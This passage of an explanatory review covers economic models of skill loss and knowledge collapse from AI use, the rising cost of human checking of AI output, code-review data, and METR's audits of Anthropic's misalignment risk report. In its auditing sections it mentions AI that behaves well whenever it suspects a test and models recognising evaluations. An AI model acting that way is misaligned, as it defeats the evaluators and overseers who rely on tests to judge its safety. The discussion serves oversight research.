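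Two theoretical papers model how one person's offloading could harm others. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) assumes that AI learns from what workers do. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies the general knowledge that people build up together.

### How workers come to depend on AI

In Cai's model, workers try to hit a moving target, such as the best way to word a claim while courts keep changing the rules. A worker's skill is how precisely she can judge the target from past experience. Newcomers start at 13.5 or above on the model's scale, and someone who never uses AI eventually levels off at 29.6. Each year she gives AI a share of her work, written a below, and her skill changes as follows:

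1 ÷ new skill = 0.895 ÷ (old skill + learning) + 0.0078

learning = (1 − 0.75a) × (1 + 0.239 × (old skill − 13.5))

The numbers in the first line represent old knowledge going out of date. The 0.75 means that a worker learns only a quarter as much from work that AI does for her as from work she does herself. A worker with a skill of 20 would reach about 21.1 after a year without AI, but would fall to about 19.5 if AI did all her work.

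A newcomer may still choose AI because it helps her immediately. In one of Cai's main cases, AI raises a newcomer's accuracy from 14.5 to about 36, slightly above the 34.5 that an expert achieves alone. AI would also raise the expert's accuracy, to about 52, but the expert gains less because her mistakes are already small. Once each has paid for the AI, the newcomer's immediate gain is about twelve times the expert's.

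Skilled workers therefore do more of the work themselves, learn faster and need AI even less, while less skilled workers rely on AI, learn slowly and go on needing it. As a result, workers who start above a tipping point invest in their skill and become experts, while those who start below it drift towards a skill level of 16.4 and let AI do everything. By then, rebuilding their skill would take too much of their remaining career to be worthwhile. A newcomer who starts at 13.5 still improves slightly, so she fails to acquire the skill rather than losing it.

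Cai puts the tipping point at about 25.5 in one place and about 19 in another. The higher figure fits the other results better. If newcomers' skills were spread evenly from 13.5 to 29.6, about three quarters of them would start below 25.5, which is close to the 73% of the work that AI does in that version of the model.

Workers' choices also affect the AI, which learns from a record of everyone's past actions. The record gains new information mainly from work people do themselves, because AI's work mostly repeats what is already there. By Cai's formula, new information has a weight of about 7% in a newcomer's unaided work and about 0.2% in work she leaves to AI. As more people offload, the record goes out of date and the AI gets worse for all its users. No single worker has a noticeable effect on the record, so nobody offloads less in order to protect it.

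### What a planner would change

Economists often compare people's own choices with those of an imaginary planner who wants the best result for everyone. Cai's planner decides how much AI each worker uses, taking into account the damage to the record. The table shows the long-run results when newcomers' skills vary and when they all start at the lowest skill level, as recent graduates might.

| | Before AI | Workers choose | Planner chooses |
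|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomers' skills vary** | | | |
| Average AI use | 0 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Average skill | 25.5 | 20.3 | 23.8 |
| Quality of the record | 34.5 | 22.6 | 28.8 |
| **All start at the bottom** | | | |
| Average AI use | 0 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Average skill | 25.4 | 16.8 | 21.7 |
| Quality of the record | 34.5 | 18.1 | 27.4 |

Even the planner leaves a group of low-skilled workers dependent on AI, because they would learn too slowly to catch up within a normal career. Cai compares the best policy to apprenticeships and medical residencies, which require juniors to do a minimum amount of work themselves. But the paper is unclear about beginners, because it concludes both that the planner restricts AI most for novices and that the planner lets the least skilled workers use it for everything.

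In the long run, the planner raises lifetime welfare by 7.2% if newcomers' skills vary and by 11.8% if they all start at the lowest skill level. Getting there takes decades, and in the meantime many people do worse work because they have to use less AI. Once Cai counts this transition, the gains shrink to about 1.5% and 0.3%.

A gain of 0.3% could easily disappear in practice. The planner in the model knows every worker's unaided skill and enforces the rules for free, but a government would have to test people and check that they were not secretly using AI, which could cost more than the policy was worth.

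### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of a quarter for learning with AI rests on a bold calculation. Cai takes the 17% lower exam scores in the trial by Bastani and colleagues to mean that chatbot users learned 83% as much over a month, then raises 0.83 to the twelfth power to conclude that they would learn only 11% as much over a year. One exam can't show that the damage compounds this way. Cai also wrongly describes the Polish colonoscopy study as randomized and gives little weight to evidence that AI can help people learn.

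Cai also tests other values for how much people learn when they use AI. The split between experts and dependent workers has already faded when people learn three quarters as much with AI as without it, and the trap disappears when they learn equally well. Even then, the planner raises long-run lifetime welfare by at least 4%, because people's own work still improves the record.

The results are more sensitive to the price of AI, which Cai chose partly because it produces a meaningful mix of workers. If the price roughly doubled, the planner's long-run gains would fall from 7.2% to 0.8% and from 11.8% to 2.1%, because workers would already be doing more themselves and the planner would have less to correct. Cheaper AI would increase the gains, making the model more relevant if prices keep falling.

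Another weakness is that most of the change in the model takes 50 to 100 years, yet the model assumes that AI improves during that time only if its data improve. Cai acknowledges that AI companies also improve their systems through better designs and more computing power. Those improvements could easily outweigh a slow decline in the data.

### Whether Cai's experts gain

Experts don't profit from other people's loss of skill in this model. Each worker's pay depends on her own output, so a shortage of experts doesn't raise it. An expert who works alone has an accuracy of about 34.5 whether or not her colleagues offload. Cai is inconsistent about whether experts use some AI. If they do, they lose a little when the AI gets worse.

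People who depend on AI suffer most. A worker in the trap would have an accuracy of about 51 if the record were as good as it was before AI. If all newcomers start at the bottom and offload freely, her accuracy falls to about 35, roughly a third lower, because so many others have also offloaded their work.

She is still no worse off than if AI had never existed. Anyone in the model can ignore AI and work as before, so people use it only if they expect to benefit. Newcomers' lifetime welfare rises by 7.0% or 13.8% when AI arrives, because they do good work from the start instead of after years of practice. The harm is that AI helps them less than it could have. Real workers may be worse than those in the model at judging the long-term damage to their skills, and AI could then leave some of them worse off.

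### Private answers and shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that good decisions need both general and specific knowledge. A patent lawyer, for example, has to know both what courts generally accept and how her client's invention works. In their model, specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.

People acquire both private answers and shared knowledge through the same effort. In an example from the paper, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets her own system working again. If she also explained the problem on Stack Overflow, many other programmers would benefit, but she would gain little. In the model, people make an effort only for the private answer, and shared knowledge grows as a by-product. Shared knowledge also needs constant renewal because the world changes.

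In the main model, AI gives people specific answers but adds nothing to shared knowledge. As its answers improve, people make less effort, and shared knowledge shrinks. This makes effort even less rewarding, because specific knowledge is worth less to people who lack the general knowledge to use it.

Suppose a lawyer needs to be right about both the law and the invention. Without AI, she is right about the law 90% of the time and about the invention 70% of the time, so she gets both right in 63% of cases. An AI that raises her accuracy on the invention to 90% immediately lifts her success rate to 81%. If shared legal knowledge then declines until lawyers are right about the law only 80% of the time, her success rate falls to 72%, which is still above the original 63%.

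Now suppose that a more accurate AI gets the invention right 95% of the time, but lawyers learn so little that they are right about the law only 60% of the time. The success rate falls to 57%, lower than without AI. These numbers are invented and leave out the effort people save, but they show why, past a certain point, making AI more accurate can lower welfare. Once the advice is good, improving it further adds little, while any loss of general knowledge affects every decision.

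### When shared knowledge collapses

Shared knowledge can vanish altogether if people cut their effort enough when its reward falls. The threshold in this model is an elasticity of effort of 4, meaning that people cut their effort by 4% when its reward falls by 1%.

If shared knowledge is already close to zero and then halves, the reward for effort falls by about 29%, and the effort needed to stop further decline falls by three quarters. When the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is 4, people's effort also falls by three quarters. When the elasticity is higher, effort falls by more than that, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

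Above an elasticity of 4, a society can sustain its shared knowledge only if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the amount needed, and past a critical accuracy no starting amount is enough. Below 4, shared knowledge settles at a level above zero, but more accurate AI still lowers that level and eventually lowers welfare too.

An elasticity of 4 is very high, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real elasticity. They suggest it may be lower in professions such as medicine, because minimum years of training oblige people to learn.

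### Pooling knowledge and limiting AI

In the model, welfare always rises when people pool what they learn more effectively. If more people share their findings, the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes specific knowledge more useful and gives people more reason to learn.

But pooling has strongly diminishing returns. When the pool is large, each tenfold increase in its size raises the AI accuracy that society can tolerate by only about the same amount. The method of pooling matters too. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a companion paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds that replacing several specialized AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one subject. A shared library of patent cases may therefore be safer than one AI system that summarizes all of law.

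The more controversial proposal is to make AI less accurate on purpose. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the main paper, warns that AI gives people less reason to learn. It describes a policy that would start with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, the kind that gives tailored advice or acts for its user, to let shared knowledge recover. A permanent cap would then hold the AI's accuracy at the best level. In the main paper, a regulator does this by adding random noise to the AI's advice. A society that still has enough shared knowledge can skip the moratorium, but one that has lost too much can't recover even with a complete ban.

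The case for the moratorium leaves out the welfare lost during the transition. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so even a few bad decades don't affect the average. In Cai's model, counting the transition removed most of the benefit of intervening.

A regulator would also have little room for error. In societies that pool knowledge very widely and are at risk of collapse, the best AI accuracy is more than 80% of the level that destroys shared knowledge. A cap on accuracy set 25% too high would therefore cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. Setting the cap correctly would require knowing the elasticity of effort, which the paper does not estimate.

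In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026), Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its own product worse and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit. A limit would also be hard to defend to a patient whose hospital could have given her better advice without it. Kallel and El Louadi see more hope in rules for particular professions and in warnings like those on medicines. They prefer to strengthen universities, professional bodies and open collections of knowledge, which a country can do alone.

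### AI that makes its own discoveries

Both models become less alarming if AI can produce new knowledge itself. AI systems already do this in mathematics, where software can check many of their proofs without a human expert. Kallel and El Louadi also point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere.

Cai replies that AI can teach itself only where it gets clear and frequent feedback, as in games, formal mathematics and predicting protein structures. A lawyer may not learn that a claim was badly worded until a competitor challenges it in court years later. Cai argues that in such work AI still depends on people's judgments or on results that only people can supply.

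Cai also tests an AI that contributes more new information. The planner's gains rise slightly, because people use the better AI more and contribute less themselves. But the most inventive AI tested adds only as much information as a beginner's work, while an expert's work adds almost five times as much. The test therefore gives little evidence about an AI that discovers things no expert has found.

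Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model so that AI adds a fixed amount to shared knowledge in every period. Kallel and El Louadi overlook this extension when they criticize the model for ruling out AI-made knowledge. In the extension, shared knowledge can no longer fall to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. This only partly answers the criticism, because AI adds the same amount however good it becomes. If more accurate AI also made more discoveries, shared knowledge could grow even as people made less effort. Kallel and El Louadi add that AI could help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report.

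The objection mostly holds in mathematics, because a checked proof adds to shared knowledge no matter who found it. But people must understand the proof before they can build on it without AI, and this worries the organizers of STOC. The models are more plausible for law, management and much of medicine, where checking an answer is slow or expensive.

### How people respond to AI

The strongest evidence that AI reduces knowledge sharing comes from Stack Overflow. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that activity there fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release.

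This fits the model, but it doesn't show that programmers as a group know less. They may now solve the same problems in private chats or on their companies' internal sites. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems and share those solutions. Kallel and El Louadi think this second possibility would refute the model if it turned out to be common.

One proposed study would compare teams that receive AI at different times and record how often people contribute to public collections. It would have to separate people who contribute less from those who stop altogether, and follow discussions that move out of public view. Even then, it would measure how sharing responds to AI, which is not quite the elasticity in the model, because a lawyer might study as hard as ever but stop publishing what she learns.

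Kallel and El Louadi also propose testing whether the AI's own advice gets worse as shared knowledge shrinks, which they call the theory's most distinctive prediction. This would not test the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, which holds the AI's accuracy fixed. In that model, people lose the general knowledge they need to benefit from the AI's advice. In Cai's model, the advice itself gets worse as the data gets worse.

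Kallel and El Louadi also object that the model divides knowledge into two fixed types, so it can't include new skills that people develop by working with AI. They note that Socrates feared writing would make people forgetful, and that similar fears about printing proved wrong. They admit that this history can't settle the matter, since AI can take over the reasoning itself, whereas writing only stored its results.

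### The missing older generation

Everyone in the knowledge-collapse model is identical and works for a single period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, a reply to the paper, Robbins argues that the model therefore leaves out the people who do most to preserve knowledge. Robbins draws on anthropologist Kristen Hawkes's research on how grandmothers help younger relatives survive. In every human population studied, roughly a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive.

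In a profession, the equivalent would be a senior lawyer who teaches because she cares about her juniors or her reputation. AI doesn't remove those reasons, so she keeps adding to shared knowledge even when younger people stop. Robbins notes that this has the same mathematical effect as the fixed amount of AI-made knowledge in the extension, and keeps shared knowledge from falling to zero. Robbins therefore wants paid positions for experienced practitioners to correct what AI systems produce, rather than a policy that makes AI worse.

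This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse, but it is weaker against the prediction of a long decline. If today's juniors never become experts, they will have less to teach the next generation in thirty years, however willing they are. The paper's extension also suggests that a steady supply of knowledge can still leave a society with very little of it.

Robbins's older generation comes closest in this debate to a group that keeps its skill while others lose theirs. The original model has no such group and no wages, so nobody in it can earn more because their skill has become scarce. In that model, everyone loses when shared knowledge shrinks, and later generations bear most of the loss.

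A senior lawyer could experience both effects. Suppose she can charge 12% more because few colleagues have her skill, but her work is worth 15% less because the profession understands the law less well. She would be about 5% worse off. If the decline in shared knowledge reduced the value of her work by only 5%, she would be about 6% better off.

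## Whether people can still audit AI systems

A senior lawyer whose skill has become scarce may be able to charge more for checking AI drafts as well as for writing her own. She gains, but her clients pay more to find out whether an AI made a mistake. If the price rises far enough, some will stop having AI drafts checked.

### Drafts, systems and safety claims

People check AI in several ways that need different skills. A lawyer can check a single AI-drafted patent application before filing it. An auditor can measure how often a drafting assistant fails across thousands of drafts. Outside experts can judge a developer's claim that its AI is safe, for instance that it won't deceive users or break out of a test environment.

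To check a draft, a lawyer has to recognize a badly worded claim. Another AI may help her, but she must be able to do it herself when that AI is down or she has reason to doubt it. If each check takes an hour, 10,000 drafts a year would keep about six lawyers busy full time.

Auditors of a whole system need far fewer hours because they can work from a sample. If they pick 300 drafts at random and find no serious errors, they can be about 95% confident that the assistant makes such errors in fewer than 1% of drafts. This holds whether the assistant writes ten thousand drafts a year or ten million. But the auditors must be able to recognize serious errors. If they catch only half, they need to check about 600 drafts for the same confidence. They also need to know some statistics, and enough law to decide which errors are serious.

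Checking a sample of an AI system's work is nearly useless for catching rare disasters. Ruling out a failure that happens once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 checks, and an AI that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could pass every one. People who judge a developer's safety claims therefore have to assess the argument behind them, including whether the tests measured the right thing, whether the developer's monitoring would catch bad behaviour, and what the developer may have overlooked. A small team can do this, but its members must understand how companies train AI systems and be free to disagree with the developer.

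### When an expert costs too much

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, examine an economy in which AI does most of the work and people mainly direct and check it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.) In their model, the cost of checking a task is:

cost of checking = checker's wage × delay ÷ experience

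The delay is the time before an error becomes apparent. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code won't run, but an investor may wait years to learn that a company was a bad investment. Catalini and colleagues count the delay as a cost because the checker remains responsible until the result is known. Experience lowers this cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

Suppose a checker with an experience level of 1 charges $40 and works on a task with a delay of 2, so the check costs $80. An expert with an experience level of 2 is twice as efficient but charges $100, two and a half times as much, so her check of the same task costs $100. A firm that will spend at most $90 on the check won't hire her.

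When few people can audit AI, their skill earns them higher pay, but that can also make audits too expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this "verification cost disease". In their model, many firms then use the AI's work unchecked because it is so cheap, and other people bear part of the harm when it fails.

The firm in the example could hire the cheaper checker for $80, so the problem is serious only if that checker would miss the errors. The formula leaves this out, because in it experience lowers the cost of a check without making it more likely to catch errors. An expert who catches more failures can be worth far more than she costs, as in the earlier insurance example. Nobody has measured the delay and experience levels for real jobs either, so the formula shows how a premium could discourage auditing but not how often it does.

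Catalini and colleagues expect firms to keep hiring experts where mistakes would cost the firm itself a lot, as in healthcare and finance. Elsewhere, firms would check samples or rely on automated tests. The best-paid experts might gather in a few large companies that can afford to guarantee an AI's work and pay for its failures. Both the experts and the companies, which would have few rivals, would gain. No data support this prediction yet.

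### Less practice, and corrections that train the AI

The same paper has an equation for how expertise grows and fades:

change in expertise = δ × theory^γ × (practice at work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × expertise

Here δ is how fast people learn and d is how fast expertise fades. The weight γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, and σ ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how realistic the simulated practice is.

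Expertise eventually settles at the level where people gain skill as fast as they lose it. With a theory weight of 0.3, this level is proportional to practice raised to the power of 0.7. If AI takes over 75% of the practice, long-run expertise falls by about 62%. If realistic simulations then restore half of the original practice, people practise 75% as much as before, and their long-run expertise is about 18% below its original level.

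If an hour of simulation teaches only half as much as an hour of real work, the loss is 38%. Studying more theory is a poor remedy, because people would need about 25 times as much to make up for the missing practice. The weight of 0.3 is only an illustration. Catalini and colleagues argue that the weight is well below 1 in many high-stakes jobs, but they don't estimate it.

In the cost formula, a 62% loss of experience makes each check about 2.6 times as expensive at the same wage. The paper also acknowledges that simulation is limited because an AI can learn a task from any simulator that reproduces it perfectly, so people may get the best simulated practice in the jobs they are about to lose.

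Experts may also help automate their own work. When a patent lawyer corrects an AI's draft, she creates an example that the next version can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". In their model, an expert sells her corrections as long as today's pay exceeds the future pay she expects them to cost her. Since other lawyers will supply similar corrections anyway, refusing would protect very little of that future pay. The fees that AI companies now pay lawyers and physicists fit this account.

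The curse should be weaker in fields that keep changing. When courts change the rules, for example, old corrections lose some of their value and an AI company has to pay for new ones. But auditing could become harder as an AI learns from experts' corrections. It would make fewer of the errors that experts know how to find, so a growing share of its remaining errors would be ones they tend to miss.

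### Twice as much code, with a smaller share reviewed by people

Software companies offer the best record so far of what happens to checking when AI multiplies the amount of work to check. Programmers usually submit a proposed change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI.

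At one company, the average active developer submitted about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people who reviewed changes rose to only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that human reviewers commented on also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and they approved about half of changes without commenting.

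People were probably checking more in total than before. Because the volume had tripled, these percentages imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) a faulty change fell slightly, and there was no sign of trouble in the developers' own follow-up fixes either. This is evidence that code quality does not collapse as soon as people check a smaller share of the work.

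The revert data is weaker evidence that the unchecked code was sound. A company reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and his colleagues also warn that reverts don't capture code that will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have done a good job, or the human reviews may never have caught much. The study can't separate these explanations, and it covers only one company, which gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools.

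Human review has also become thinner in open-source projects, where code and reviews are public. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written per thousand lines in early 2024. For code without detectable AI use, the figure was 46%. Yet a person still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, the same share as before.

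People who review code now often use AI. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review, and 89% checked whether an AI's comments were valid. Their reviews therefore show how well people review code with AI's help, and nobody in these studies tested what the reviewers could find without it.

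### A better checker, a weaker backup

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes over the ordinary work that keeps operators in practice and leaves them to deal with emergencies, which demand the most skill.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organization that uses people and an automated checker to find errors. While the checker works, human skill still helps find some errors, but it adds less when the checker is better, so the organization pays for less practice and training. The table shows the share of errors the organization catches in a simulation where the checker works for a long time and then fails.

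| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organization stops all routine practice. When the checker fails, the organization's staff do little better than people with no special training, who would catch about 13% of errors. Retraining closes most of the gap, but only after many errors have got through.

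The organization in this simulation pays for all the harm its errors cause and knows that skills will fade. Over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker, compared with 15.0% with the weakest. Its choice is therefore reasonable if every error matters equally, but much harder to defend where one missed error could be a disaster. Errors may also be more common when the checker fails, for example if the same software update introduces bugs and disables the checker.

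Retraining can't protect decisions that people make before it takes effect. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and new training starts to help four periods after the checker fails. To stay above the required skill level until then, they need to start about 37% above it, because 1 ÷ 0.9³ is about 1.372.

An organization can also tell its staff to be more suspicious. If staff who had relied on the best checker flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they immediately catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%, but they also waste more time on sound work.

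All these figures come from a simulation, and there is still little evidence that checkers really lose skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) adds another objection to the Polish colonoscopy study, that the number of adenomas found per examination didn't fall significantly. It also cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. But AI can take over much more of the thinking than calculators can, which also limits the earlier comparison to writing.

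People may also misjudge how well they can check an answer. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four math problems, from a simple percentage to an optimization problem with several constraints. Participants who used ChatGPT said whether they believed its answer and whether they could prove it correct.

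Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest. On the hardest one, people's belief that the answer was right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points and their confidence that they could prove it by 13.8 points. Apparently some people trusted answers they knew they couldn't check.

The study is too weak to show that using AI caused this. It had no control group, and participants rated their own ability to prove an answer without having to prove one. People also make more mistakes on harder problems, with or without AI. The percentages may not come from the same people, since 95.2% is 20 out of 21, the size of the first group, and 47.8% is 11 out of 23, the size of the third.

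### Whether AI can check AI

Human skill matters less if machines can do the checking. Software can check mathematical proofs and test a program thousands of times, and AI reviewers can read every line of code without getting tired. Catalini and colleagues accept that people can safely use an AI they don't understand if its results are easy to check, as with many proofs and predicted protein structures.

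Adding a person also doesn't always help. Margondai and colleagues discuss an analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments used older and simpler AI, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that a human reviewer must make a system safer.

A machine can only check what someone has asked it to check. Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts a list of names and asks for a proof that the names always come out in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name passes, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The proof is correct, but the programmer forgot to require that the program keep all the names. A second proof checker would not help, because noticing the mistake requires understanding what the software is for.

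AI reviewers can also miss the same errors, so a fairly mediocre human checker can be more useful than a second AI that is much better on average. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 100 errors, and a second AI that normally catches 90% of errors looks for them. If the two make unrelated mistakes, only 10 errors remain. But if neither AI can recognize 60 of the errors, the second catches 36 of the other 40, and 64 remain. A person who catches only half of all errors, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the first AI's, would leave 50.

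How often this happens depends on how much the AI's errors overlap with those of its reviewer. Catalini and colleagues assume that using AI to check AI makes the problem much worse, but they don't measure the overlap. An AI from another company might miss different errors, and a test against real-world results might expose errors that every AI reviewer misses. People can also miss the same errors as an AI. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second AI that both rely on the same faulty reference material.

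People will probably check a shrinking share of AI outputs on routine work with a clear right answer, and this may do little harm. Someone still has to decide what the checks should cover and find out whether the automated checkers work. That takes fewer people than reading every output, but more skill than approving changes without comment.

### METR's audits of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means that an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody had noticed, but it acknowledged that the models might recognize tests more often than it believed. The report included a review of the assessment by Anthropic's own Claude, the kind of checker most likely to share the models'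 blind spots.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, so the reassurance weakens as the models improve.

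The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A skilled reader could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed its argument without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions before publication.

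METR had much more access for two assessments that followed in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates AI research was low, but thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Greater access also meant that more had to be kept secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed material that might have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but other experts, however skilled, can't check how METR reached those conclusions.

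In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR as an example. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre alongside some of them.

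The objection about authority is convincing, since a company can withdraw the permission an auditor depends on. The charge that METR isn't independent needs some qualification, because METR has published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. Training more experts would solve only part of the problem, because they would also need a right to see the evidence and publish what they find.

### Practice, liability and public auditors

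Employers could schedule unaided practice for the people who check AI, as nuclear regulators do for reactor operators. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed American operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and every operator takes an operating test each year.

Hours of practice alone don't prove that someone has kept a skill, and an employer may not record them. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2016 that the aviation regulator couldn't easily determine how often pilots flew by hand. Gan and Gan therefore propose testing reviewers on work that contains planted errors. The organization would count both the errors reviewers find and the sound work they wrongly flag, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect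 score.

With 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones, such a test can distinguish people who catch half of all errors from people who catch 90%, but it can't reliably detect a small decline from one period to the next. In the simulation, requiring staff to always be able to catch at least half of all errors without the checker adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best one.

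AI companies could test whether their staff understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent experts choose projects at short notice and question the people responsible, who would have to answer without AI. These interviews resemble STOC's author videos but allow follow-up questions. If nobody on the team understands an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

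Such audits wouldn't have to cover every project. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At 90 minutes each, the meetings would take about 26 hours, although the auditors would need much longer to prepare. If only 5% of projects would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organizations have the necessary expertise and that nobody has yet tried the method.

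Making companies liable for unchecked output would give them a reason to spend more on checking. The firm that would pay at most $90 might raise its limit to $120 if it faced lawsuits over errors, and it could then afford the $100 expert. Liability works less well when an error shows up years later or nobody can trace it to the AI. Liability also won't necessarily preserve human skill. The organization in Gan and Gan's simulation bears all the harm from its errors and still catches only 21.5% of them when its best checker fails.

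Weak liability makes things worse, though. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it. A company that is liable for its mistakes will check more, but it may need a separate rule requiring practice to keep people ready for rare failures.

Publicly funded auditors would not depend on an AI company for their income. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should help pay for checking. When one team discovers how a system fails, every other user can learn from it, so companies acting alone tend to do too little checking. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory outside audits in which the company can't choose its auditor.

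Public auditors would have to compete with AI companies for scarce experts. A budget of $3 million buys 30,000 hours at $100 an hour, but only 20,000 if the companies bid the rate up to $150. The experts would earn more per hour, and the public would get a third fewer hours of auditing. Governments could train more auditors, but this would take years, and the fall in junior hiring may leave fewer people to train.

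Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan note, the Act doesn't specify how these people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they have.

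Without such a test, an employer could try to meet the duty by having someone click "approve". That person might take the blame for a system they had no real chance to understand or control, a danger the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A useful duty would have to give overseers enough time for each check, the power to stop the system, and regular tests of what they can find without AI.
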